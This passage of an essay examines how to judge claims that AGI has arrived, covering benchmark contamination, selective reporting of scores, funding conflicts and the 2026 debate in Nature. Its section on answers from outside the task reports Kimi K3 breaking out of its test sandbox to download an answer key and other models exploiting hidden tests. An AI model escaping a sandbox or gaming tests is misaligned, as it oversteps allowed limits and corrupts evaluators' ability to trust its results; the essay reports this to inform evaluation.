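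2. Were the test items held out? Failure is a high score on questions whose answers were on the internet before training ended, because the system may have memorised them.
3. Did people and rival systems take the test under the same conditions? A comparison fails if the new system could search the web and try each question ten times, but people and rivals got one try and no search.
4. Which system produced the result? Failure is a score from an expensive research version in an announcement about a cheaper product. The model's name is not enough, since the harness alone can change a score greatly, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.
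5. How much did people help? An announcement fails if it credits the machine alone when somebody rephrased the problem, corrected mistakes or picked out the promising attempts.
6. Did the company report failures? The warning sign is a success with no count of the attempts. A system with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent try has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in twenty (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88).
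7. Could outsiders test the system? Failure is a company that marks its own work. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) makes this complaint about the intern, because OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade.
8. Does the test match the scope of the claim? This covers construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and also breadth. An exam in one subject cannot support a claim about the whole range of human cognition.
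9. Who gains if people believe the claim? The bad case is an announcement just before a company raises money, with nothing in it that outsiders can verify.

The last check, motive, is a reason to examine the other eight more closely, not evidence that a claim is false. Those eight do not all matter equally. If a test does not measure what the company claims, that is enough to reject an announcement of AGI, however well the company ran the test. A company may have a good reason to refuse outside access, such as security, but outsiders then have less reason to believe its claim.

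A company can do better on the first check by dropping the word AGI. In October 2025 Altman called the term "hugely overloaded", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. He said that OpenAI would aim for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and define what that means, instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. A dated goal is much easier to check if it has its own precise definition, set before the result.

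### The checks applied to an invented announcement

Suppose a company called Larkfield announces that its new system has achieved AGI. The system scored 89% on an exam of 400 written office tasks, and people averaged 80%.

According to a technical appendix, 300 of the 400 tasks had been on the internet for two years and 100 were private. The system completed 356 tasks, 285 of them public and 71 private. It could search the web and had five attempts at each task, and Larkfield counted the best. The people had one attempt and no web access, and they did equally well on the public and private tasks.

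| Tasks counted | Attempts allowed to the system | System | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | Best of five | 89% | 80% |
| 100 private | Best of five | 71% | 80% |
| 100 private | First only | 62% | 80% |

The system's score falls from 95% on the public tasks to 71% on the private ones. People found the two sets equally difficult, so contamination is a more likely explanation than harder private tasks. Counting only first attempts lowers the private score to 62%. With 100 tasks, the margin of error is roughly ten points either way, but even the top of that range is below the human average. The system also had web access that the people lacked, so it might do worse against them under equal conditions.

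Larkfield's staff restarted the system on 30 tasks where it got stuck, and it then completed all 30. If those count as failures, its total falls from 356 to 326, or 81.5%, and most of its lead disappears even by the company's own method. The tested version ran twenty copies of the model at once, but customers will get one. Larkfield, which plans to sell shares in two weeks, does not define AGI, report whether it tried other exams, or allow outside tests.

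The claim is overstated because even a perfect score would have covered only written office work, which leaves out most of what an adult can do or learn. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the system can, with web access, complete about 60 to 70% of office tasks it has not seen before.

It is still unknown whether Larkfield's claim was wishful or fraudulent. Both figures in the headline are accurate, and the company published the details that undermine the headline, which is some evidence that it didn't intend to deceive. Its managers may have believed the headline because they wanted to. An email in which one of them called the 89% meaningless before approving the announcement would be evidence of fraud.

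### Denials need evidence too

A claim that no machine can do something is also a capability claim, and sceptics can overstate it in the same ways. WIRED's *What’s AGI, and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical?* (2023) reports that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, offered "Skater" and "Market" when asked for ten six-letter words with "k" as the third letter. WIRED repeated the test with different phrasings. Even when the first list was right, the model often apologised and then gave wrong answers to follow-up questions.

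This was reasonable evidence in April 2023, because WIRED used a current model, tried more than once and published the replies. The test showed that a system that could pass a bar exam was unreliable at something much simpler. It is not evidence about the systems of December 2026 unless somebody repeats it on them. Low scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, went out of date within months.

Sceptics also need to state a threshold. The same WIRED article mentions two good candidates. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, wondered when a computer would be able to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed testing whether a machine could do human jobs, such as accounting, construction and marriage counselling. A sceptic who chooses a test like these can be proved wrong, but one who says only that machines don't "really" understand has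 not said what result would count against that view.

Changing the threshold after a machine passes is not always dishonest, because a test may turn out to be easier to exploit than anyone expected. But the sceptic should admit that the old prediction failed, explain the test's flaw in a way that doesn't depend on who passed it, and name a new threshold before the next result. Marcus and Brundage avoided much of this trouble by writing down ten tasks three years ahead and agreeing to let judges decide. Believers can shift thresholds too. Dropping physical tasks from common definitions of AGI, for example, made the goal easier to reach.

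A sceptic who calls an announcement fraudulent is making a claim about somebody's state of mind, which failed benchmark checks cannot prove. Critics have interests too, since a reputation for exposing hype can bring them readers and speaking invitations.

### Funding, share sales and the press

Pressure to announce breakthroughs is much older than today's AI companies. In *Comments on "The State of Technology in Artificial Intelligence"* (1977), John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", mocked a summary of the field's achievements. It reminded him of a scene in a Western novel where the villains make a man dance by shooting at his feet. He likened each one-paragraph accomplishment to another leap, made in response to a demand for the last fiscal year's breakthroughs.

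Much of the pressure to overstate now comes from investors. Tech Policy Press' *Why tech hype is rising* explains that venture capital firms bet on many start-ups at once, hoping that one will grow at least tenfold in value. This favours founders who promise a radically different future over those who promise a modest improvement. *Towards a Socioeconomics of Hype* draws on interviews with 37 entrepreneurs, engineers, technologists and investors in New York's AI scene. The interviewees distinguished their own work from that of the "hype-beasts" in San Francisco, but they used and profited from the same ideas about how AI would transform the world.

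The Tech Policy Press article *Expanding hype literacy to protect democracy* argues that hype is never accidental, because technology companies and their chief executives craft it to attract attention, funding and clients. This goes too far, since it assumes intent before anyone has examined a particular claim. It also doesn't account for McDermott's researcher, who is the first person misled by the name UNDERSTAND.

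Share sales add a more immediate motive. On 8 June 2026 Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published *Built for broad benefit*, which forecasts that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They also call the incentives of commercial and national competition "hard to escape". Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports that the post appeared alongside OpenAI's announcement that it planned to sell shares to the public. The label AGI can also affect a contract. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft ties the term to making a great deal of money.

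The timing does not prove that the forecast was insincere. In September Altman said that OpenAI was delaying its share sale amid concerns about AI safety (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). A company interested only in selling shares quickly would have had little reason to delay, although OpenAI still has a reason to impress investors before a later sale.

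Warnings can also serve a company's interests, because an AI must be powerful to be dangerous. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, notes that within the same fortnight both companies called for a global slowdown, released flagship models and filed to sell shares. Fortune (2026) observes that an essay on AI risks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly mentions the company's "constitution" for Claude, a document that also distinguishes Claude from competitors' products.

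A warning can help a company's brand and still be sincere. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that this "is not a marketing stunt" and that many executives tone down their fears for the press. Coxon was leaving the company and criticising it, so his testimony is better evidence than a press release that insiders believe the warnings, though it is not evidence that the warnings are correct.

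Journalists help decide which claims the public hears. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, 2026) describes news media as both monitors of technology hype and possible contributors to it. *AI Hype in Journalism* (Dodds, Mine and colleagues, 2026) traces hype partly to journalistic norms and partly to the prestige of technical expertise, which gives weight to industry leaders' vague promises. Coxon's account suggests that press attention may also lead executives to understate what they believe in order to sound sensible.

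The companies defend speaking early. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening. When Altman announced the goals for automated research in October 2025, he admitted that OpenAI might "totally fail" but said the possible effects made openness a matter of public interest, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Amodei told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI producers have a duty to be honest about what is coming.

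Giving people time to prepare is a good reason to publish forecasts, especially dated ones that admit doubt. In November 2025 OpenAI predicted that AI would make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and said it was fairly confident of more significant ones from 2028, while admitting it could be wrong. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026, so a company with strong reasons to exaggerate had been too cautious. Preparation is a much weaker reason to announce that AGI has already arrived, because a false announcement gives nobody time to prepare and makes the next warning easier to ignore.

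## How can a real benchmark score support a false claim?

A benchmark score is a count of correct answers to particular questions on a particular occasion. An accurate score can still be used to support a false claim, because the claims in announcements are usually broader, covering questions the system has never been given, rival systems, or a whole kind of work.

### Questions the model has already seen

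Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of problem, but 30% of the test's items were in its training data along with their answers. If it gets every memorised item right and 60% of the others, its score is

0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.72

or 72%. In general, memorising a share m of the items adds m × (1 − a) to the score of a model whose true ability is a, as long as the memorised items are no easier than the rest. Stronger models gain less. With a true ability of 95%, the same leak adds only 1.5 points, so a strong model can have seen much of a test without its score giving this away.

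Contamination can happen without dishonesty, because developers train on text from the web, where people post and discuss benchmark questions. Developers can check for it by searching the training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test. Searching by meaning can also catch paraphrases. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on a family of small language models, describes using both methods and then rescoring the models without the overlapping items. Most scores changed by less than 2.5 points. That is reassuring, but only someone with the training data can run these searches, so outsiders have to trust the result.

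Test designers can also put a marker called a canary string in every file of a benchmark. The string is long, random and found nowhere else, so developers can search their training data for it and delete any document that contains it. If a model can complete the string, it has almost certainly trained on those files. The method fails when somebody copies the questions without the marker.

Outsiders can look for signs of memorisation by hiding part of a test item and asking the model to guess it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used this method on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed the missing part much less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some of the new ones, perhaps because the problems followed a pattern, so a correct guess does not prove memorisation.

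### A fresh copy of a school mathematics test

Another way to check a suspect test is to write a new one just like it. GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a set of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems without help from language models. They kept the new set, GSM1k, private.

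The comparison works only if the two tests are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. They then showed people four old problems and one new one, and asked them to pick out the new one. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, about what they would get by guessing (20%). In 15 minutes, other volunteers solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier.

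Some models nevertheless scored up to 8 points lower on the new test than on the old one. The Phi and Mistral families dropped at almost every model size, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate the old questions word for word also tended to drop more, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause.

The strongest models may have seen the old questions too. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company kept the test out of only that model's training data. They think it more likely that strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them, which fits the arithmetic above. The weaker models also had some ability that didn't come from contamination. Phi-2's score dropped by 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

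### Leaks in 2026

Contamination has since become much easier to see. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have had their initial training on text but have not been tuned to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write the next questions in the test, in order and with their answers, and reproduced a typing error from the original.

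The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question and its reference answer. ERNIE did this for 96% of the items in HumanEval, a programming test, and 80% of those in GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did it for 9% and 0.8%. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last among the four models.

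This correction is too harsh as an estimate of ability, because a model may be able to solve some of the questions it has memorised. In the invented example, it would reduce the score from 72% to 42%, although the true ability is 60%. It also appears too harsh for ERNIE. The published figures imply that ERNIE correctly answered about 86% of the GSM8K questions it did not write out, compared with 91% of all GSM8K questions. It may also have memorised some of the questions it did not write out, so it is unclear how much the confirmed leak affected its score.

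To test coding agents, researchers have changed existing tasks instead of writing new ones. MaxxBench alters the requirements or the starting code of 89 programming tasks, and updates the reference solutions and tests to match. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Memorisation is one possible explanation, but the developers may have trained on many similar tasks without using the test itself, or some of the changes may have made the tasks harder.

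### When a flawed test rewards memory

Memorised answers are especially useful on a badly made test. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from public software projects. A model reads a description of each problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. A correct fix that used another name would fail, while a model that had memorised the original fix would pass.

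OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks for up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one task from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another project's code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a task and its solution given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for leaks.

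OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken as well. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. Others required something the instructions left out, so a model could pass them only through a lucky guess or prior knowledge.

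### Answers from outside the task

An agent can also aim for a high score instead of doing the task as asked. While GPT-5.2 worked on one SWE-bench problem, its written reasoning included "Hidden tests will check new behavior". Expecting a test is fine, but a model that identifies which test it is taking can produce what scores well, even where the user's instructions ask for something else.

Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have been exposed to the hidden tests for Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. An earlier study by Schaeffer and Räuker found that 23.3% of the model's attempts included grading rules that existed only in the hidden tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the check on 63 tasks and found possible cases in nine, compared with one for the previous model, Kimi K3. In another test, the researchers asked the model to list its instructions for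 harmonising a tune in the style of Bach. Its list included the permitted range of each of the four voices, which the hidden tests checked but the instructions did not mention.

The Bach example is weak evidence by itself, because any harmony textbook gives similar ranges. Schaeffer and Räuker's other finding is stronger evidence. When they edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, the model kept following the hidden rule.

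In a cybersecurity test, Kimi K3 reached the open internet, downloaded the benchmark's answer key and read the solution, according to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). An automatic scorer that looked only at the final answer would have counted this as a success. Evaluators have to read the record of what the agent did to catch this, or cut off its internet access before the test begins to prevent it.

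### The best of many tries

Scores vary from run to run even when nothing has leaked. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that the same model, in the same harness and on the same 113 programming tasks, scored 31.0% (35 tasks) on the public leaderboard and 26.5% (30 tasks) in the researchers' own run. The researchers had trained an improved version that scored 43.4%. They reported a gain of 12.4 points over the public figure, though the gain over their own run was 16.9 points.

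A less careful developer can use this variation to manufacture an improvement. Suppose a company enters several equally good versions of a model in a contest where each deserves 1,200 points. Luck pushes some scores up and others down, and the company publishes only the highest. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the expected gain depends on how many versions it enters and how large a typical error (one standard deviation) is:

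| Versions entered | Expected gain if a typical error is 5 points | Expected gain if a typical error is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 15 |
| 27 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 11 | 22 |

Chatbot Arena is a contest of this kind. Visitors to the website type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model, allowing for the strength of its opponents. A model rated 100 points above another is expected to win about 64% of the votes between them, and one rated 11 points above is expected to win about 52%.

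In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied records of about two million of these contests. They found that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta privately tested 27 versions in the period before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and Google tested 10 between January and March, while academic laboratories tested none.

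To measure the effect of luck, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and the paper discloses this interest in the result.

Arena, which runs the site, disputed much of this. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. The overlap supports the researchers' point, though, because a company that can choose which score to publish will publish the higher one.

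The two sides also disagree about how much a company can gain. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation but report its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, matching the table's figure for a typical error of 5 points. Arena's estimate seems more realistic for luck alone. A company whose versions really differ in quality can gain more, but part of that gain reflects a better model.

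Arena adds, correctly, that the advantage disappears as new votes come in after release, but companies announce their scores on release day, before those votes exist. Arena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. In an earlier reply, Arena had stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison objected that this missed the main problem, because the company can still use the scores to choose which model to release and keep the other scores secret.

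### Meta's Llama 4 entry

Meta's launch of Llama 4 caused a different problem, because the version with the high score was not the one people could download. Willison (2025) reproduces the launch text, which gave a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model. He also quotes the site's operators, who said that Meta had customised this version to appeal to human voters and should have made that clearer. They added the public version, which AiNews reports ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

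Meta told TechCrunch that it experiments with many versions, that the version it entered was "chat optimized", and that it had now released its open model for developers to customise. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's defence that the benchmark site's rules did not expressly forbid customised entries, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name.

The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times when he left the company that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He left on bad terms, so his account calls for some caution, but it agrees with what outsiders had already found. The rating of 1417 was real, but it belonged to an "experimental chat version" and not to the downloadable model, and readers could easily miss that label.

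### Who paid for FrontierMath?

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. OpenAI soon reported a record score on it for its o3 model. Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark until around the time of the o3 announcement, and even then it did not explain what access OpenAI had.

Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the questions and solutions for all but a holdout set of 50. Epoch was still completing that set, and OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the funding publicly. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was paying, although the agreement did not prevent Epoch from telling them.

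A developer can benefit from having a test even without training on it. It can see which kinds of problem its model fails and collect similar ones, or compare several versions on the test and release the best. In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. That agreement may not cover the other uses. OpenAI has denied using the problems to guide o3's development at all.

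Nothing published shows that OpenAI misused its access. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the company had reported its score accurately, but according to The Decoder he said that Epoch could not vouch for it without testing the model on the holdout set. Epoch accepted that it should have been more open and promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part. Epoch can publish any company's results on the problems, which is a useful safeguard, but it could not share the questions and answers with others without OpenAI's permission, so rival developers lacked the same chance to prepare.

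### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

All these problems concern whether the score is fair. Even a fair score can mislead if the test does not measure the ability it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well benchmark designers deal with this question, known as construct validity.

The review started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones. Twenty-nine expert reviewers checked the remaining 522 and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. They recorded how each benchmark's designers defined the ability being tested, chose the tasks, scored the answers and justified their conclusions.

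| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that the test measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Takes all its items from whatever data were easy to obtain | 12.3% |

Of the definitions that designers gave, 47.8% were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Taking questions from convenient sources can also bias a test in ways that are hard to notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score does not show that a model can handle awkward ones.

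These counts are approximate, because two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published outside the conferences, including some of those that appear most often in announcements. Still, fewer than one benchmark in six came with any estimate of uncertainty, and modest disagreement between reviewers would not change the conclusion that most lack one.

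Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, though they think contamination has probably contributed to rising scores. Its problems also require reading comprehension, which the benchmark does not separate from reasoning. A company can therefore say that a model scoring 95% on GSM8K is good at school mathematics problems, but it needs other evidence to say that the model is good at logical reasoning.

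Psychologists have two standard ways to check what a test measures. Scores on a reasoning test should correlate with scores on other reasoning tests (convergent validity), and less strongly with scores on tests of something else, such as factual recall (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. The second is likely harder to pass, because Krakauer found that scores on different benchmarks largely rise together, which makes it difficult to show that any one benchmark measures something distinct.

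### What a trustworthy score report contains

Many published scores come without the details a reader would need to detect any of this. Several companies released new models in the first week of September 2026. Marie (2026) observed in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that, by the published scores alone, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 would be the best coding agent, ahead of GPT-6. But the companies gave so few details about harnesses, prompts and methods that the comparison meant little.

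*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of the test that OpenAI had stopped recommending, gives much more detail. It lists each result by model, harness and level of effort, with a 95% margin of error for every run. One model, Inkling, scored 84.1% in one harness and 91.6% in another. Agents had 50 minutes per task, and most of the Claude and GPT models ran without web tools. The testers graded each solution in a fresh copy of the software environment so that leftover changes from the agent's session could not affect the result.

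Unusual test conditions are acceptable if the report states them. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) discloses that its testers multiplied the time limits on one benchmark by 12, up to a maximum of 12 hours, and averaged four runs. Readers can therefore see that the results are not comparable with scores under the normal limits. The report also leaves scores taken from other publications out of its rankings because those tests had different settings.

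A report of a benchmark score should include how many versions the developer tested, how the developer checked for contamination, who paid for the benchmark, who had seen the questions, and who marked the answers. An outside tester should first show that its test setup works, as the Center for AI Safety did in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by reproducing the scores OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4.

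All of this can fit in a short paragraph, such as this one about an invented coding model: "The version on sale solved 398 of 642 tasks (62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 66%). It had one attempt and 50 minutes per task, in the benchmark's standard harness, with no web access. We tested two other versions, which scored 59% and 61%. The tasks had never been public, and a university group that we did not pay ran the test and marked the results. All the tasks are repairs to existing programs, so the score does not show whether the model can design a new one."

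## Did the 2026 claims that AGI has arrived hold up?

Executives made the best-known claims that AGI arrived in 2026, and the score people most often quoted to support them came from one benchmark. Researchers had already argued for the same conclusion more carefully, without relying on any single product or score.

### The argument that AGI is already here

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the chatbots of the time to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but people now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could run many kinds of program. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected early language models to be seen the same way. They argued that fixing every flaw in the models would mean building a superintelligence, which is a different project.

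They pointed to the range of topics, languages and tasks the models could handle, the types of input and output (such as text and images), and "instructability", the ability to take on a new task from a description or a few examples. Earlier AI systems could do only what their engineers had prepared them for, but a user could ask a language model for something its developers hadn't imagined.

Their claim covered only information tasks that people can pose and answer in ordinary language, and whose results can be measured. Much of the work that agents did badly at Epoch AI in late 2026, such as designing a clear chart, falls partly or wholly outside those limits.

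Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, made a broader case in a Comment for the journal Nature in February. The four researchers work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. Based on the passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* and an account that Johnson wrote for the University of California, their argument runs roughly like this:

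1. People have general intelligence.
2. We recognise it in other people from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads or expecting them to be perfect.
3. We should judge machines by the same standard.
4. Current language models do at least as well as many people whom we consider generally intelligent.
5. Therefore current language models have general intelligence.

They sort the evidence for the fourth premise into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The second includes gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they do not require because hardly any human achieves it. They say the best models have reached the first two. Johnson also mentions a March 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked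 the actual people.

### What human imperfection proves

Chen and colleagues are right that no individual has every human ability. A person who cannot read music or do algebra is still generally intelligent, so it would be unfair to reject a machine for failing at one of those things. The shortfall argument therefore fails if it requires a machine to have every ability that any human has.

People lack some abilities too, but certain gaps could still disqualify a machine. People's gaps are mostly in skills they never learned, and they can usually fill some of them with practice. Lasting memory is different, because nearly everyone has it and uses it to learn the rest. People with severe amnesia are still intelligent, but someone who could no longer form new memories couldn't learn most jobs, so they would no longer cover the ordinary human range. A machine could likewise be intelligent without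 having human breadth.

The argument switches between these two questions. The Comment, as quoted by Daily Nous, starts from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". When critics object that language models have no bodies, Chen and colleagues call the objection anthropocentric, saying that people would consider a disembodied alien intelligent. Daniel Story, a commenter on the site, notes that the opening definition already measures intelligence by what humans can do. A highly intelligent alien could fail to meet it. Chen and colleagues could avoid this problem by excluding physical skills from the start, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, but they would still need to show that models can do almost all of the remaining tasks.

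Olympiad medals and conversations do not show that a machine has broad abilities, because good exam results are weaker evidence of breadth for a machine than for a person. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made this point themselves in 2023. When a person passes a well-made law exam, we reasonably assume that they can do many related things too, but developers often train a model narrowly for the kinds of question on the test. It is therefore fair to hold people and machines to the same standard of ability but ask for more evidence from machines, just as an employer would want more evidence from an applicant known to have practised only past exam papers.

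The philosopher Tim Maudlin takes this further in the comments on Daily Nous. He imagines an enormous table that lists a suitable reply to every possible message. The table could produce a perfect conversation, yet nobody would call it intelligent, so good conversation alone does not prove intelligence. We take the same behaviour as a sign of intelligence in a person partly because we know how people come to produce it. But the example does not show that language models work like the table. They can solve problems written after their training ended, which a table of old answers could do only if it happened to include those problems.

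Chen and colleagues answer some objections better than others. Critics complain that models need far more data than children, and they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. This is a good answer if the question is how well someone plays chess now, but a much weaker one if general intelligence includes learning new skills, because a worker who needed ten years to learn each new task would be of little use in a changing job.

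Their reply about invented facts has a similar weakness. They say that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. One commenter on Daily Nous answers that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which subjects they know less well, and that their mistakes tend to be in those subjects. A language model's mistakes are harder to predict. This matters because a colleague who knows where to expect errors can check those parts of the work.

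In February 2026 the evidence did not support the claim that models could do almost all human cognitive tasks. The best systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out the following month, and agents matched professionals on fewer than one in twenty of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Neither result measured the models alone, because both scores later rose partly through better software. But if Chen and colleagues want to count what that software adds, they need to show what the whole system can do, and most of their evidence was about answering questions.

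### The reply in Nature

Nature also published a short response from Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus. Marcus posted a longer version on his website, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. It accuses Chen and colleagues of changing the meaning of AGI and confusing benchmark scores with general intelligence.

The charge of redefinition is partly right. The three critics cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. On that definition, a system has to act and cope with new situations, as well as answer questions. Chen and colleagues drop part of this by saying that intelligence does not require a system to set its own goals. But AGI never had one original, shared meaning. In 1997, Gubrud already cared mainly about whether machines could replace people in industrial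 and military work. The critics overlook that history when they treat economic definitions as a recent weakening of the idea.

The critics' point about benchmarks is stronger. Developers have a financial reason to train models on material that closely resembles popular tests, and a model that does well on a test may do much worse when conditions change slightly. The critics cite medical studies in which models still answered correctly after researchers removed essential information, which suggests that the models were using something other than the details of the case. However, Chen and colleagues say explicitly that no single test is decisive, so it is unfair to say their argument rests on the Turing test.

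The three critics also argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs that included people, and the pigeons could then do the same with new photographs. Nobody concluded that pigeons could reason like humans. But we would find a pigeon's limits by giving it a different task, which is also a test of behaviour. The example therefore supports using more varied tests, but gives little reason to think that behavioural evidence can never be enough.

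One experiment they describe does use a more revealing test. Researchers asked people and language models to rate the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models answered confidently. A test that recorded only the final ratings would have missed this difference, which matters because knowing when not to answer is a useful ability.

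Other evidence in the reply is weaker or has dated quickly. It cites an economist's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but companies can be slow to adopt even a very capable machine. The critics also played down AI's solutions to some little-known mathematical problems, saying they came from rapidly recombining existing techniques. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, nobody can dismiss AI's mathematics on the grounds that the problems are obscure. But that proof is an achievement in one field, and the critics' main point was about breadth.

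### September 2026

A few days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. Information Age reports that he also said AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close. AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release* notes that the announcement came soon afterwards.

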